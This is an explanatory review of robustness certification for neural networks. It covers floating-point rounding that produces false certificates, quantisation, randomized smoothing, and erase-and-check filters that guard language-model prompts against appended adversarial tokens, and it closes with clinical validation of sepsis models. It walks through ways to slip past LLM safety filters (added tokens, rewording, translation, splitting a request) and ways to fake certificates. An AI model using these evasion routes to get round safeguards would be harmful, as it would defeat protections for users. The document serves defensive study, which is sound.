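In model theft, an attacker sends many inputs to a system and trains a copy on its answers. No certificate prevents this, and the copy can help the attacker find adversarial examples, because an example that misleads one network often misleads others.

### Robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement

Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that ℓp distances leave out rotations and many other changes. They argue that a security-critical system should still at least be robust to small ℓp changes, since a change that nobody can see shouldn't alter the label. Robustness to ℓp changes also supports wider guarantees. For example, a rotation certificate uses the same tools to bound an angle. They doubt that anyone can formally define "looks the same", and an attacker could fool a second network used to judge whether inputs look the same.

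This is a good argument for robustness at small distances, where few changes alter the right answer. It is a weaker argument for certificates, because a network can meet the requirement without a proof, and training for certification usually lowers ordinary accuracy. Mangal and colleagues reply that this loss isn't inevitable. If the classes are far enough apart, some function is perfectly accurate and robust, and a Lipschitz check can certify it exactly. They accept that training may not find such a function and that a larger network may be needed.

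How much the requirement matters also depends on what an attacker controls. Someone designing a web advertisement to get past an image-based ad blocker can set every pixel, but someone painting marks near a runway can't set every pixel in a camera's picture. Anyone able to edit that picture digitally could replace it instead of making tiny changes. For the camera, sensitivity to tiny changes may be more a sign of poor learning than a likely means of attack. Mangal and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained for robustness tend to be more accurate on the inputs where they are robust, but this correlation does not show that a certificate makes the whole system safer.

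### Does certification end the cycle of attack and defence?

Mangal and colleagues argue that certification ends the cycle in which new attacks keep defeating new defences. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) explains that one adversarial example inside the certified radius refutes a certificate, but not an empirical result such as 70% robust accuracy, which already allows for failures.

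If the proof is sound and holds for the running software, no future attack can change a certified input's label within the certified radius. But the cycle of attacks and defenses continues everywhere else. At a radius of 8/255, even the best network in the 2026 competition's tests left nearly two-thirds of CIFAR-10 images without a proof of a correct and stable label. An attacker can also use a patch or a perturbation measured in another norm, or change what the picture shows while staying inside the radius. If the system rejects inputs without certificates, an attacker can cause rejections on purpose, as Mangal and colleagues acknowledge.

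### Do certificates breed false confidence?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may even harm security. They warn of "security theater", in which a claim of "guaranteed" robustness could lead a developer to see no need for other protection. They also warn that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where adversarial examples cannot be and can search elsewhere, so only trusted users should see the certificates.

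The warning about overconfidence is plausible, but they offer no study of developers who use certified models. Instead, they draw an analogy with differential privacy, which protects personal data by adding noise, and where a formal guarantee can be used as advertising. They call for research on how people understand certificates. In 2023, Mangal and colleagues wrote that certified defences were not widely adopted, so there may have been few developers to study.

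Attack results can mislead in the same way, as early tests of defensive distillation did. Cullen and colleagues concede that a certificate can improve security without solving the whole problem, and they object mainly to how researchers present it. Stating the norm, the radius and the test data would remove much of the ambiguity. They add that readers would still need a sense of scale, because a radius of 2 around a picture might include every picture in one dataset and no other picture in another.

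## Does the proof hold for the software that actually runs?

Most verifiers prove robustness for a network that calculates with exact real numbers. A computer rounds almost every result, so the deployed program computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof. The difference is usually too small to matter, but it can produce a false certificate, meaning that some input change within the certified distance alters the deployed model's label.

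### Rounding, precision and order

Computers store most network values as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision, the usual format for neural networks, uses 32 bits and keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216), but only the even ones just above that. Double precision uses 64 bits and keeps 53 binary digits.

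Calculating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives the exact answer, 1, in double precision. In single precision it gives 0, because that format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. Changing the order to 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

A single neuron may add thousands of products. The order in which they are added depends on the processor, the software library and even the batch size, which is the number of inputs processed at once. The network's file does not specify this order. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that ONNX, a common format for exchanging networks, omits details that a proof about the running program would need.

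### The first false certificates

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to show that rounding can systematically defeat a complete verifier. They trained small networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 and took 32 certified images from each dataset. They darkened each image until the verifier could only just certify it, which meant that some permitted change brought the margin almost to zero. Then they tried tiny random variations of that change until rounding pushed the margin below zero.

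They repeated the search for five ways of running the same network in PyTorch, a widely used software library. The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. A fast convolution method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of these. A simpler method on the same graphics processor accounted for only 8.

The verifier could only just certify the darkened images. CROWN, whose looser bounds leave some margin, certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard could still make CROWN produce a false certificate, but only with a network they had built for that purpose.

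Jia and Rinard reject the precaution of proving robustness at a distance of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the gap is wide enough to cover rounding errors. Someone who supplies the network can scale its values to make those errors larger.

Rounding also affects the verifier's own calculations and can make the computed certified radius slightly larger than the true one. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found adversarial examples in this narrow gap. On handwritten digits, their attack succeeded up to 23% of the time against a linear classifier and up to 15% against a neural network. It succeeded less often when they also allowed for rounding in the measured distance. They propose rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, which corrects the verifier's arithmetic but does not account for rounding in the deployed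 network.

### A sound verifier can be wrong about the running program

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier that is sound for a network computed in exact arithmetic can be unsound for the deployed version. Even if the verifier rounds all its bounds safely, it can miss an output that the program produces by adding numbers in a different order.

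Suppose a verifier calculates 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ from left to right in single precision. No step needs rounding, so the verifier's lower and upper limits are both 2²⁴ + 2. A program that starts with 2²⁴ and adds the ones one at a time returns 2²⁴, which lies outside those limits.

Szász and colleagues tested real verifiers by altering a digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on the computing environment. One version labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 64-bit arithmetic. Another version's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same graphics processor when the batch size increased from 1 to 10. All eight verifiers they tried, including Beta-CROWN, issued false certificates for a version whose behaviour depended on arithmetic precision.

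An ordinary network is very unlikely to behave like this by accident. The result matters most to developers who download or buy a model and rely on a verifier to decide whether to trust it.

If the program always uses one known order of operations, precision and rounding rule, interval bounds that follow the same steps cover its output. But *TAO* (2025) notes that making results exactly repeatable slows computation and takes engineering work. Another option is a verifier that allows for different orders. Continental (2026), a car-parts company that works with the same research group, presented two such verifiers in February 2026, ahead of publication.

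### A separate allowance for rounding

Lipschitz certificates usually leave some slack, because they assume the network is as sensitive near every input as it is at its most sensitive point. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asked whether this slack is enough to cover rounding errors in the network's floating-point arithmetic. The certifier he tested used exact fractions and had a machine-checked proof of correctness, so only rounding in the network could make its certificates false.

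Murray tested three normally trained networks, one each for digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, and found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. He then searched for false certificates at the standard ℓ2 radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, using images that an ordinary 8-bit file can store. He found none for any test image, though the search could have missed some.

Murray next altered the weights so that large values inside the network cancelled out in exact arithmetic but left rounding errors behind. The digit network's accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and its Lipschitz constant did not change. This time, the search refuted 24 certificates for digits (0.25% of those issued), 204 for clothing (2.5%) and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9%).

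A larger Lipschitz constant cannot solve the problem. Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the running network has no Lipschitz constant. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the exact network and subtracts a separate bound on rounding. Let m be the computed margin at the input x, K the Lipschitz constant of the margin, and ε the radius. Let E₀ be a limit on the rounding error in the margin at x, and E₁ a limit on that error at any input within ε. The certificate requires

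m − E₀ − Kε − E₁ > 0.

The exact margin at x is at least m − E₀. Moving to another permitted input can reduce it by up to Kε, and rounding there can reduce it by up to another E₁. If m − E₀ − Kε − E₁ is positive, the running network keeps the same label for every permitted input. For example, with m = 0.50, K = 1 and ε = 0.3, the margin left before accounting for rounding is 0.20. Rounding limits of E₀ = 0.05 and E₁ = 0.06 reduce it to 0.09, so the label still cannot change.

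The program computes limits on the rounding error one layer at a time. A layer can magnify the error it receives by roughly its largest stretching factor, and it adds new error in proportion to the size of the values it handles. The program also checks that no value becomes too large for the number format. The limits hold regardless of the order in which the products are added, which deals with one of the problems that Szász and colleagues raised.

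The new check rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. The table shows how much the check lowers certified accuracy for normally trained networks in single precision.

| Images | ℓ2 radius | Rounding ignored | Rounding bounded | Bounded with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
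| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision before deployment to measure the size of its internal values and rounding errors, so the program could make less pessimistic worst-case assumptions. The share of CIFAR-10 images certified, including those the network mislabeled, fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, and the measurements raised it to 32.95%.

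CIFAR-10 lost so much because the rounding limits grow with the size of the input. The average ℓ2 size of its images, as calculated for these limits, is 207 times the certified radius, compared with 35 times for the handwritten characters. The two networks have the same hidden layers, so network size does not explain the difference.

The check takes milliseconds per image on a laptop. But the check certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, which many processors use to save time and memory. Murray tested only networks without convolutions, and the theory does not yet cover processors that merge several operations into one. Most other verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, assume that the network runs in exact arithmetic, so most published certified accuracies describe the network as it would behave in exact arithmetic.

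### How the competition checks counterexamples

Rounding also makes it hard to judge a disagreement between two verifiers. Earlier verification competitions allowed a counterexample to exceed the stated limits by a small tolerance. Suppose a network is robust up to a distance of 0.1 but changes its label at 0.10001. A proof of robustness up to 0.1 would be correct, but the tolerance could also allow a counterexample at 0.10001.

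In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required a counterexample's input to obey the limits exactly. They ran it through the network with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for running networks in the ONNX format. If the output clearly violated the property, the counterexample counted and could overturn another tool's proof. If the output violated the property only when allowed a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still received full points, but the other tool's proof stood.

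The new rule makes the judgement repeatable, but the reference program also rounds numbers. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that in very close cases the verdict can still depend on how the network is run.

### Quantisation

Quantisation replaces a network's floating-point numbers with small integers, often of 8 bits, so that it runs faster and uses less memory. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, showed that this can make a robust network vulnerable, or the reverse, and that using more bits does not always make the network more robust.

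For example, suppose a network keeps its label as long as an internal value is at least 0.3, and the exact value is 5/16, or 0.3125. Rounding to one binary place gives 0.5, rounding to two gives 0.25, and rounding to three gives 0.375 if ties round up. The label therefore survives rounding to one or three places, but not to two.

A certificate for the original network therefore does not apply to the integer version, which a verifier has to analyse directly. The method by Giacobbe and colleagues took a median of 3 hours and 41 minutes to find an attack on a digit classifier with 890 neurons. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation* (Henzinger, Rus and colleagues, 2022) later built the integer rounding into certified training and moved the verification to graphics processors.

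Integer addition gives the same exact result in any order, as long as no sum exceeds the largest number the format can hold. Jia and Rinard therefore suggest quantisation to make the verifier and the running program agree. A developer who plans to quantise a network anyway should certify it afterwards.

The old certificate may also remain valid after quantization. *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) describes a method that guarantees the same labels as the floating-point network while reducing computation by a factor of 3.8 on average. If both versions give the same label to every permitted input, a valid certificate for one also holds for the other.

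### The noise in randomized smoothing

The smoothing theorem assumes that a noisy copy of one image could also have come from a nearby image. Voráček and Hein (2022) showed in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that rounding can break this assumption. When a computer adds noise to a number, rounding makes the possible results depend on the starting number, so a base classifier could use the last digits to recognise the original image.

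In an example with a single input value, the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 even though an input 0.82 away received the other label. Voráček and Hein warn that a dishonest company could use the same weakness to fake certificates on a known test set. The functions that generate random noise also round their results, which is another possible gap between the proof and the software.

Their solution is to round noisy pixels to whole brightness steps and draw these rounded values directly, using random integers and precisely calculated probabilities. In the example, the new procedure certified a radius of only 0.6, which is correct. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.5, both procedures certified 50.2% of 500 images at a radius of 0.5. When the new procedure reused the same noise for every image, it took 9.87 seconds per image, compared with 9.82 for the old one. There is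 little reason to keep the unsound procedure for image classifiers.

### Preprocessing and updates

A certified radius applies to the numbers that enter the network, which may be on a different scale from the original data. If the software divides every brightness value by 0.25 before the network receives it, a certified radius of 0.1 at the network's input is 0.025 on the original scale. A developer who reports 0.1 without converting it overstates the protection fourfold.

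A retrained model needs new certificates, and the work this takes depends on the method. For Murray's CIFAR-10 network, calculating the layers' stretching factors took 19.5 seconds, and certifying each image then took a few milliseconds. A verifier that splits the problem into cases can take far longer. If it reached a time limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 5% of 10,000 images, those images alone would take almost six days on one machine.

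A small update may not need a full new proof. Murray cites methods that bound the difference between a network and a pruned or quantised version of it. If the old margin is at least 0.3 for every permitted input and the update can change it by at most 0.1, the new margin is at least 0.2. These methods assume exact arithmetic, so rounding error must still be accounted for separately.

An update can also invalidate a certificate when the weights stay the same, for example by changing the software library or the processor. Whether the update needs regulatory approval is a separate question.

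### What must match

Before relying on a certificate, a developer should check that these are the same in the certified and the deployed system:

- The network's structure and weights, after any pruning, merging of layers or quantisation.
- The number format at every step, including the format used for adding products and the treatment of values close to zero. Murray found that TensorFlow, another common library, replaces the very smallest single-precision values with zero.
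- The order of operations, which means fixing the library version, processor, compiler settings and batch size. This is unnecessary if the proof covers every order.
- The preprocessing, including cropping, resizing, colour order and scaling, and the units of the certified radius.
- The rule that turns scores into a label, including what happens when rounding makes two scores equal.
- For randomized smoothing, the base classifier, the noise level, the random sampler, the number of samples and the rule for abstaining.

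## What can be certified about language models?

A language model predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary) at a time. A prompt is the text a user sends to the model. Researchers have certified small text classifiers and filters that screen prompts, and they have begun to analyse single predictions by GPT-2, a 2019 language model. These results are far from a proof that a widely used model will never give a harmful answer.

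### Why image methods do not carry over

A word, unlike a pixel's brightness, cannot be changed by a small amount. A language model represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers, and a verifier can bound the effect of small changes to those numbers. But the changed numbers may not correspond to any text. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed GPT-2 for changes of up to 0.002 in every embedding number. They estimate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 reach only 3–7% of the way to the nearest other token, so the analysed range contains no sentence except the original.

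Certificates that cover only small changes to the input also exclude most attacks on text. While someone altering a photograph may want the change to be invisible, an attacker trying to get past a language model's safeguards can add a line of obvious nonsense.

A second difficulty is attention, the operation that lets a language model combine information from different tokens. It scores pairs of tokens by multiplying their values, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm.

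A case with one number per token shows why. Let three tokens have the values x, c and −c. To update the first token, attention gives each token with value v a weight proportional to e^(xv) and averages the three values. At x = 0 the weights are equal, and the result changes with x at a rate of

(1 + 2c²)/3.

This rate is 1 for c = 1, 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100. Because c can be as large as we like, no single number limits the slope for every input.

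*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reviews several Lipschitz bounds for attention that hold near a given input, but they grow with the length of the text and the size of its values. *LipsFormer* (2023), a design for image networks, instead changes the attention operation to compare tokens by the angle between them. It also divides the contribution of each of its N blocks by N. If no block has a Lipschitz constant above κ, the constant of the whole network is at most (1 + κ/N)^N, which stays below e^κ at any depth (about 20 for κ = 3). This bound does not apply to language models already trained with standard attention.

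A language model's output is also harder to describe than a classifier's. The model generates text one token at a time, and with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token answers. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026), which studies tampered training data, defines two properties for generated text. "Stability" means that the text doesn't change at all, and "validity" means that it doesn't change in a particular harmful way. Stability is too strict for most uses, since a good answer can be worded in many ways. Validity requires someone to define the harmful outputs, and no formula separates harmful text from harmless text.

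### Word substitutions in small models

A verifier can define the permitted changes to a text by listing acceptable synonyms for each word. It can then draw a box around the embeddings of each word and its synonyms, and use interval bound propagation to bound the classifier's margin over all the boxes. If ten words in a sentence have five choices each, including the original word, the certificate covers 5¹⁰ sentences, or about 9.8 million. It does not cover sentences with a word added, removed or moved, or with a synonym missing from the list.

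According to *NLP Verification* (2024), interval bound propagation was the first technique that researchers successfully adapted from images to text. It encloses the possible values in a box, and later work used shapes that fit them more tightly. In both cases, the region around a word also contains points that are not words. If the classifier fails at one of those points, the verifier cannot issue a certificate for it, even if it would label every real sentence correctly.

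Long texts make interval bounds looser. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested small recurrent models, which read one token at a time and carry a summary forward. The tests allowed only one token's embedding to change, up to 1,024 tokens before the output. In a run on 50 documents, the certified radius collapsed for two older designs, GRU and LSTM, but not for Mamba and a similar model. Mamba and the similar model multiply each number in the summary by a non-negative factor at every step, which interval arithmetic handles without losing precision.

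Larger models may lack the property a verifier is meant to prove. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced single words with synonyms from a standard dictionary database and found that GPT-2's predicted next token changed in 21% of cases. No sound verifier could certify stability for those inputs. The changes may be harmless, because many sentences have several sensible continuations, but a next-token certificate doesn't separate harmless changes from dangerous ones.

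### Filters that delete parts of a prompt

A developer can instead certify a filter that screens prompts before they reach the language model. The filter has only two labels, harmful and safe. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, introduced a method called erase-and-check, which works with any such filter. Its simplest version protects against text added at the end of a prompt:

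1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Remove the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flagged any version.

To prove this, suppose the filter flags a prompt P and an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end. One of the shortened versions is exactly P, so the procedure flags the attacked prompt too.

The certified accuracy on harmful prompts is therefore at least as high as the filter's accuracy on the same prompts without an attack. Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. Llama 2, a general language model instructed to classify prompts, flagged 92% of 520 harmful prompts. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, flagged all 120 harmful prompts in its test set.

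The guarantee covers only harmful prompts. A filter that flagged every prompt would have a certified accuracy of 100% and be useless, so accuracy on safe prompts matters as much. In tests with d = 20, the procedure correctly passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT, but these rates are not certified. Deleting words can make a safe prompt look harmful, as when "How do I pick a lock screen photo?" becomes "How do I pick a lock". Kumar and colleagues included shortened safe prompts in DistilBERT's training to reduce such errors.

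Two other versions of the method handle additions elsewhere in the prompt but require more computation. The table gives the number of filter runs for an input of 100 tokens with d = 20.

| What an attacker may add | Filter runs |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 20 separate tokens anywhere | More than 10²⁰ |

With DistilBERT on one graphics processor, protecting against a block of up to 30 tokens anywhere in the prompt took an average of 0.3 seconds per prompt, while protecting against just six separate tokens took 28 seconds.

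Randomized smoothing can also protect a filter, but Kumar and colleagues report much better guarantees from erase-and-check, because it needs only one version to be flagged rather than a majority. They tested a faster variant that checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It caught more than 90% of the attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds per prompt, but it has no certificate because it may skip the one version that equals P.

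### What a 20-token guarantee leaves out

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an attacker could add more than 10⁹⁰ different 20-token endings to the prompt "Write an email that tricks someone into sending me their password". If the filter flags the original prompt, erase-and-check covers all of these endings with 21 runs. The next table shows that version of the method applied to some simple changes.

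| Change to the prompt | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty meaningless tokens at the end | Yes | Removing them leaves the original prompt |
| Twenty-one tokens at the end | No | Removing 20 leaves one extra token |
| Three words at the beginning | No | The procedure removes tokens only from the end |
| "Message" instead of "email" | No | Deleting tokens cannot bring back "email" |
| A French translation | No | Deleting tokens cannot restore the English |
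| The request split over two messages | No | Neither message contains the whole original |

The filter may flag any of the uncovered prompts, but the certificate for the original prompt doesn't guarantee that it will. If it flags the French translation, that translation has its own guarantee against 20 added tokens. The version that removes a block from anywhere would cover the three words added at the beginning. No version covers the new word or the translation, because every version only deletes tokens.

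The proof also assumes that the added tokens stay separate from those of the prompt. If an attacker adds the letter "s" to "password", "passwords" may become a single token, and deleting whole tokens can't recover the original. Finally, the certificate covers only the filter's label, not the language model's answer to a prompt that the filter lets through.

### Bounds on how often a model fails

A weaker kind of guarantee limits how often a model fails on prompts drawn at random from a stated source. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p, with 95% confidence, of

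1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

If a language model answers 3,000 randomly sampled prompts without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on prompts from the same distribution is below about 0.1%. This calculation works for any model and any length of answer, since it only requires judging whether each answer is a failure. But if the person or program judging the answers misses a fifth of the failures, the upper limit rises to about 0.125%.

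The guarantee holds only on average over new prompts from the same source. If one prompt in a million causes a failure, a sample of 3,000 would have a 99.7% chance of containing no such prompt, but an attacker who found one could use it repeatedly.

*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) studied random, meaning-preserving changes to prompts. These changes shift the average values inside the model in a consistent direction. Correcting for this shift, without retraining, recovered much of the accuracy lost to the changes. It also raised the share of individual prompts with a certificate and strengthened the guarantee for the whole population of prompts. These results apply to random changes, not to those chosen by an attacker, and the paper leaves long answers to future work.

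### Bound propagation for GPT-type models

Verifiers can also bound the values inside a language model directly. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, identify the products in attention as a major difficulty. Suppose attention multiplies 1 + a by 1 − a, where a lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval bounds treat the two factors as independent and put the product between 0.25 and 2.25. The product is actually 1 − a², which lies between 0.75 and 1. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (2026) uses adjustable linear bounds for such products to verify many cases that earlier methods could not.

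Zhang and colleagues keep the products as exact polynomials where they can. They also use the fact that attention weights add up to 1. In one of their examples, three weights have ranges of 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5, and 0.2 to 0.4. The lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is always the largest. Without the constraint on the sum, the ranges would allow the first two weights to tie at 0.5.

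The table shows results for two sizes of GPT-2. The attention rows concern which token receives the most weight. The "survived attack" column gives the share of cases in which attacks found no failure.

| Property | Largest change per embedding number | Verified | Survived attack | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, first layer, 124 million weights | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 seconds |
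| Attention, second layer, 124 million weights | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 seconds |
| Attention, second layer, 355 million weights | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 45 minutes |
| Next token, against 19 likely rivals, 124 million weights | 0.002 | 90% | 90% | 18 seconds |
| Next token, against the whole vocabulary, 124 million weights | 0.002 | 40% | not given | not given |

Only the first-layer results rest entirely on calculated bounds. For later layers and for the next token, Zhang and colleagues estimated one source of error by sampling and multiplied the estimate by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 combinations of input and distance, but a sampled estimate can be too low, so these figures are strong evidence rather than strict certificates. They also proved an upper bound on this error, but on a small test model the bound was at least 75 times the estimate.

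Checking time also rises quickly with model size. The larger GPT-2 has less than three times as many weights as the smaller one, but checking its second layer took about 120 times as long. In the 2026 verification competition, the winning tool supported the transformer design that language models use, but Ladner and colleagues list only one set of text problems.

Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that verifiers do not yet scale to a whole language model, and propose checking one block of layers at a time. The method would assume a range of inputs for each block, and the verifier would have to show that each block's outputs fit inside the range assumed for the next. At one layer of GPT-2, the range they could handle was about five times too small.

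They also analysed networks that researchers use to identify which concepts are active inside a model. In GPT-2, only two or three of the 20 most active concepts provably stayed in the top 20 under the permitted changes. A safety check that relied on the top 20 would therefore have little guarantee against rewording.

### Guaranteed safe AI

All these methods ask whether an output stays the same. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose proving something about the consequences of the output instead. Their approach has three parts:

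- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or gives a limit on the probability that it does not.

One example is an AI system that translates a program from one programming language to another. The specification requires that both programs behave the same way and that the new one lacks certain security flaws. The world model only has to describe the program's permitted inputs and what an attacker can do.

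Another example is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA and must reject any sequence that could help make a pathogen. Here the world model has to relate molecular structure to disease, which is a much harder scientific problem.

Chatbot advice is even harder to certify. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a formal definition of "harmful" advice would need a very detailed world model, because the harm depends on many facts about the person and the situation. People also disagree about borderline cases. A developer could instead require that the system never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to extract beliefs from such a model. A simpler measure that usually correlates with harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it.

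Errors in the world model also accumulate over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof of safety over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

### Can anyone specify physical and social harm?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs work on complete systems of rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack, and that even with such rules, software would struggle to obtain accurate enough data about the world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal only moves the problem, since a developer must then convince others that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put the effort into identifying specific threats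 directly. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defender of the proposal called these the two most substantive critiques they knew of.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated much of this. They argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so regulators and other outsiders can challenge them. This is a real advantage, but making a guarantee easier to criticise doesn't make it more likely to be true.

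They also argue that if an AI system can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, then an accurate world model must be possible. This reply is weaker because the system's own model might be accurate without being readable, and the proposal needs one that people can inspect. For human behaviour, they suggest proving safety for a range of possible actions instead of predicting one. But if the range includes everything a person might do with a piece of advice, almost no advice could be proved safe.

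Their more modest replies are stronger. A whole system can have a specification even when its parts do not. For example, nobody can write a formula for recognising a pedestrian, but "the car does not hit anyone" is much easier to formalise. The developer can also monitor whether the world model's assumptions still hold and switch to a fallback if they fail. Proving a limited specification can also be useful on its own, for example that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials.

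Proofs have also become easier to produce since 2024, when Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even simple properties of software took highly specialised labour. They expected AI to take over much of that work. By 2026, AI tools could write proofs that a computer can check, and Ladner and Althoff used them to formalise the mathematics in their paper. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because a program checks it, and that program can be as short as a few hundred lines.

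Reducing the effort needed to produce proofs helps most where the specification is already precise, as in translating code or controlling access to a computer. It does not help define harmful advice or predict what a person will do with it.

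## What can testing before release show?

Testing can check for failures that nobody can define with a formula, because it needs only a judgement of each case. For example, a doctor can read a system's medical advice and judge whether it would hurt a patient. Testing can also cover a whole system, including its sensors, its software and the people who use it. Its value depends on which cases the tester includes and how the tester scores them.

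### From harms to requirements

Task-specific validation starts from the harms that matter in the intended use and turns each into something measurable. Take a hospital program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A missed case delays treatment. A false alarm takes staff away from other patients, and too many of them teach staff to ignore the program. Three measures capture these errors:

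- Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the program raises an alert.
- Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom it raises none.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are right.

All three depend on the threshold, the score at which the program raises an alert. Developers often report the area under the curve (AUC) instead. This is the probability that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because the AUC doesn't measure performance at any particular threshold, *Transforming sepsis management* calls for reporting sensitivity and positive predictive value at the thresholds that hospitals would use.

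The test data should come from the place where the system will be used. Suppose a program detects sepsis with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 88%. Among 1,000 patients of whom 64 have sepsis, it raises about 38 correct alerts and 112 false ones, so about one alert in four is correct. If only 18 have sepsis, it raises about 11 correct alerts and 118 false ones, so about one in twelve is correct.

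An average can also hide differences between groups of patients. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested a program from Epic Systems, a US maker of electronic health records, at three hospitals near Boston (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). The table shows the program's results at a threshold of 25.

| Age | Stays with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
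|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,049 | 62.0% | 87.6% | 14.5% |
| Under 34 | 54 | 35.2% | 99.2% | 22.9% |
| 34–69 | 445 | 58.9% | 91.1% | 15.6% |
| Over 69 | 550 | 67.1% | 67.8% | 13.7% |

The program missed nearly two-thirds of the sepsis cases among the youngest patients, and it raised a false alarm for about a third of the oldest patients without sepsis. The youngest group had only 54 cases, so sampling error alone could move the measured sensitivity for that group by about 13 percentage points either way. A tester therefore needs enough cases in every group that matters.

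### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before independent researchers had tested it adequately. In June 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, a test on data not used to develop it (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021).

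A retrospective study of a sepsis-alert program covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold of 6, the program flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The program added little to what doctors already knew, since it picked out only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

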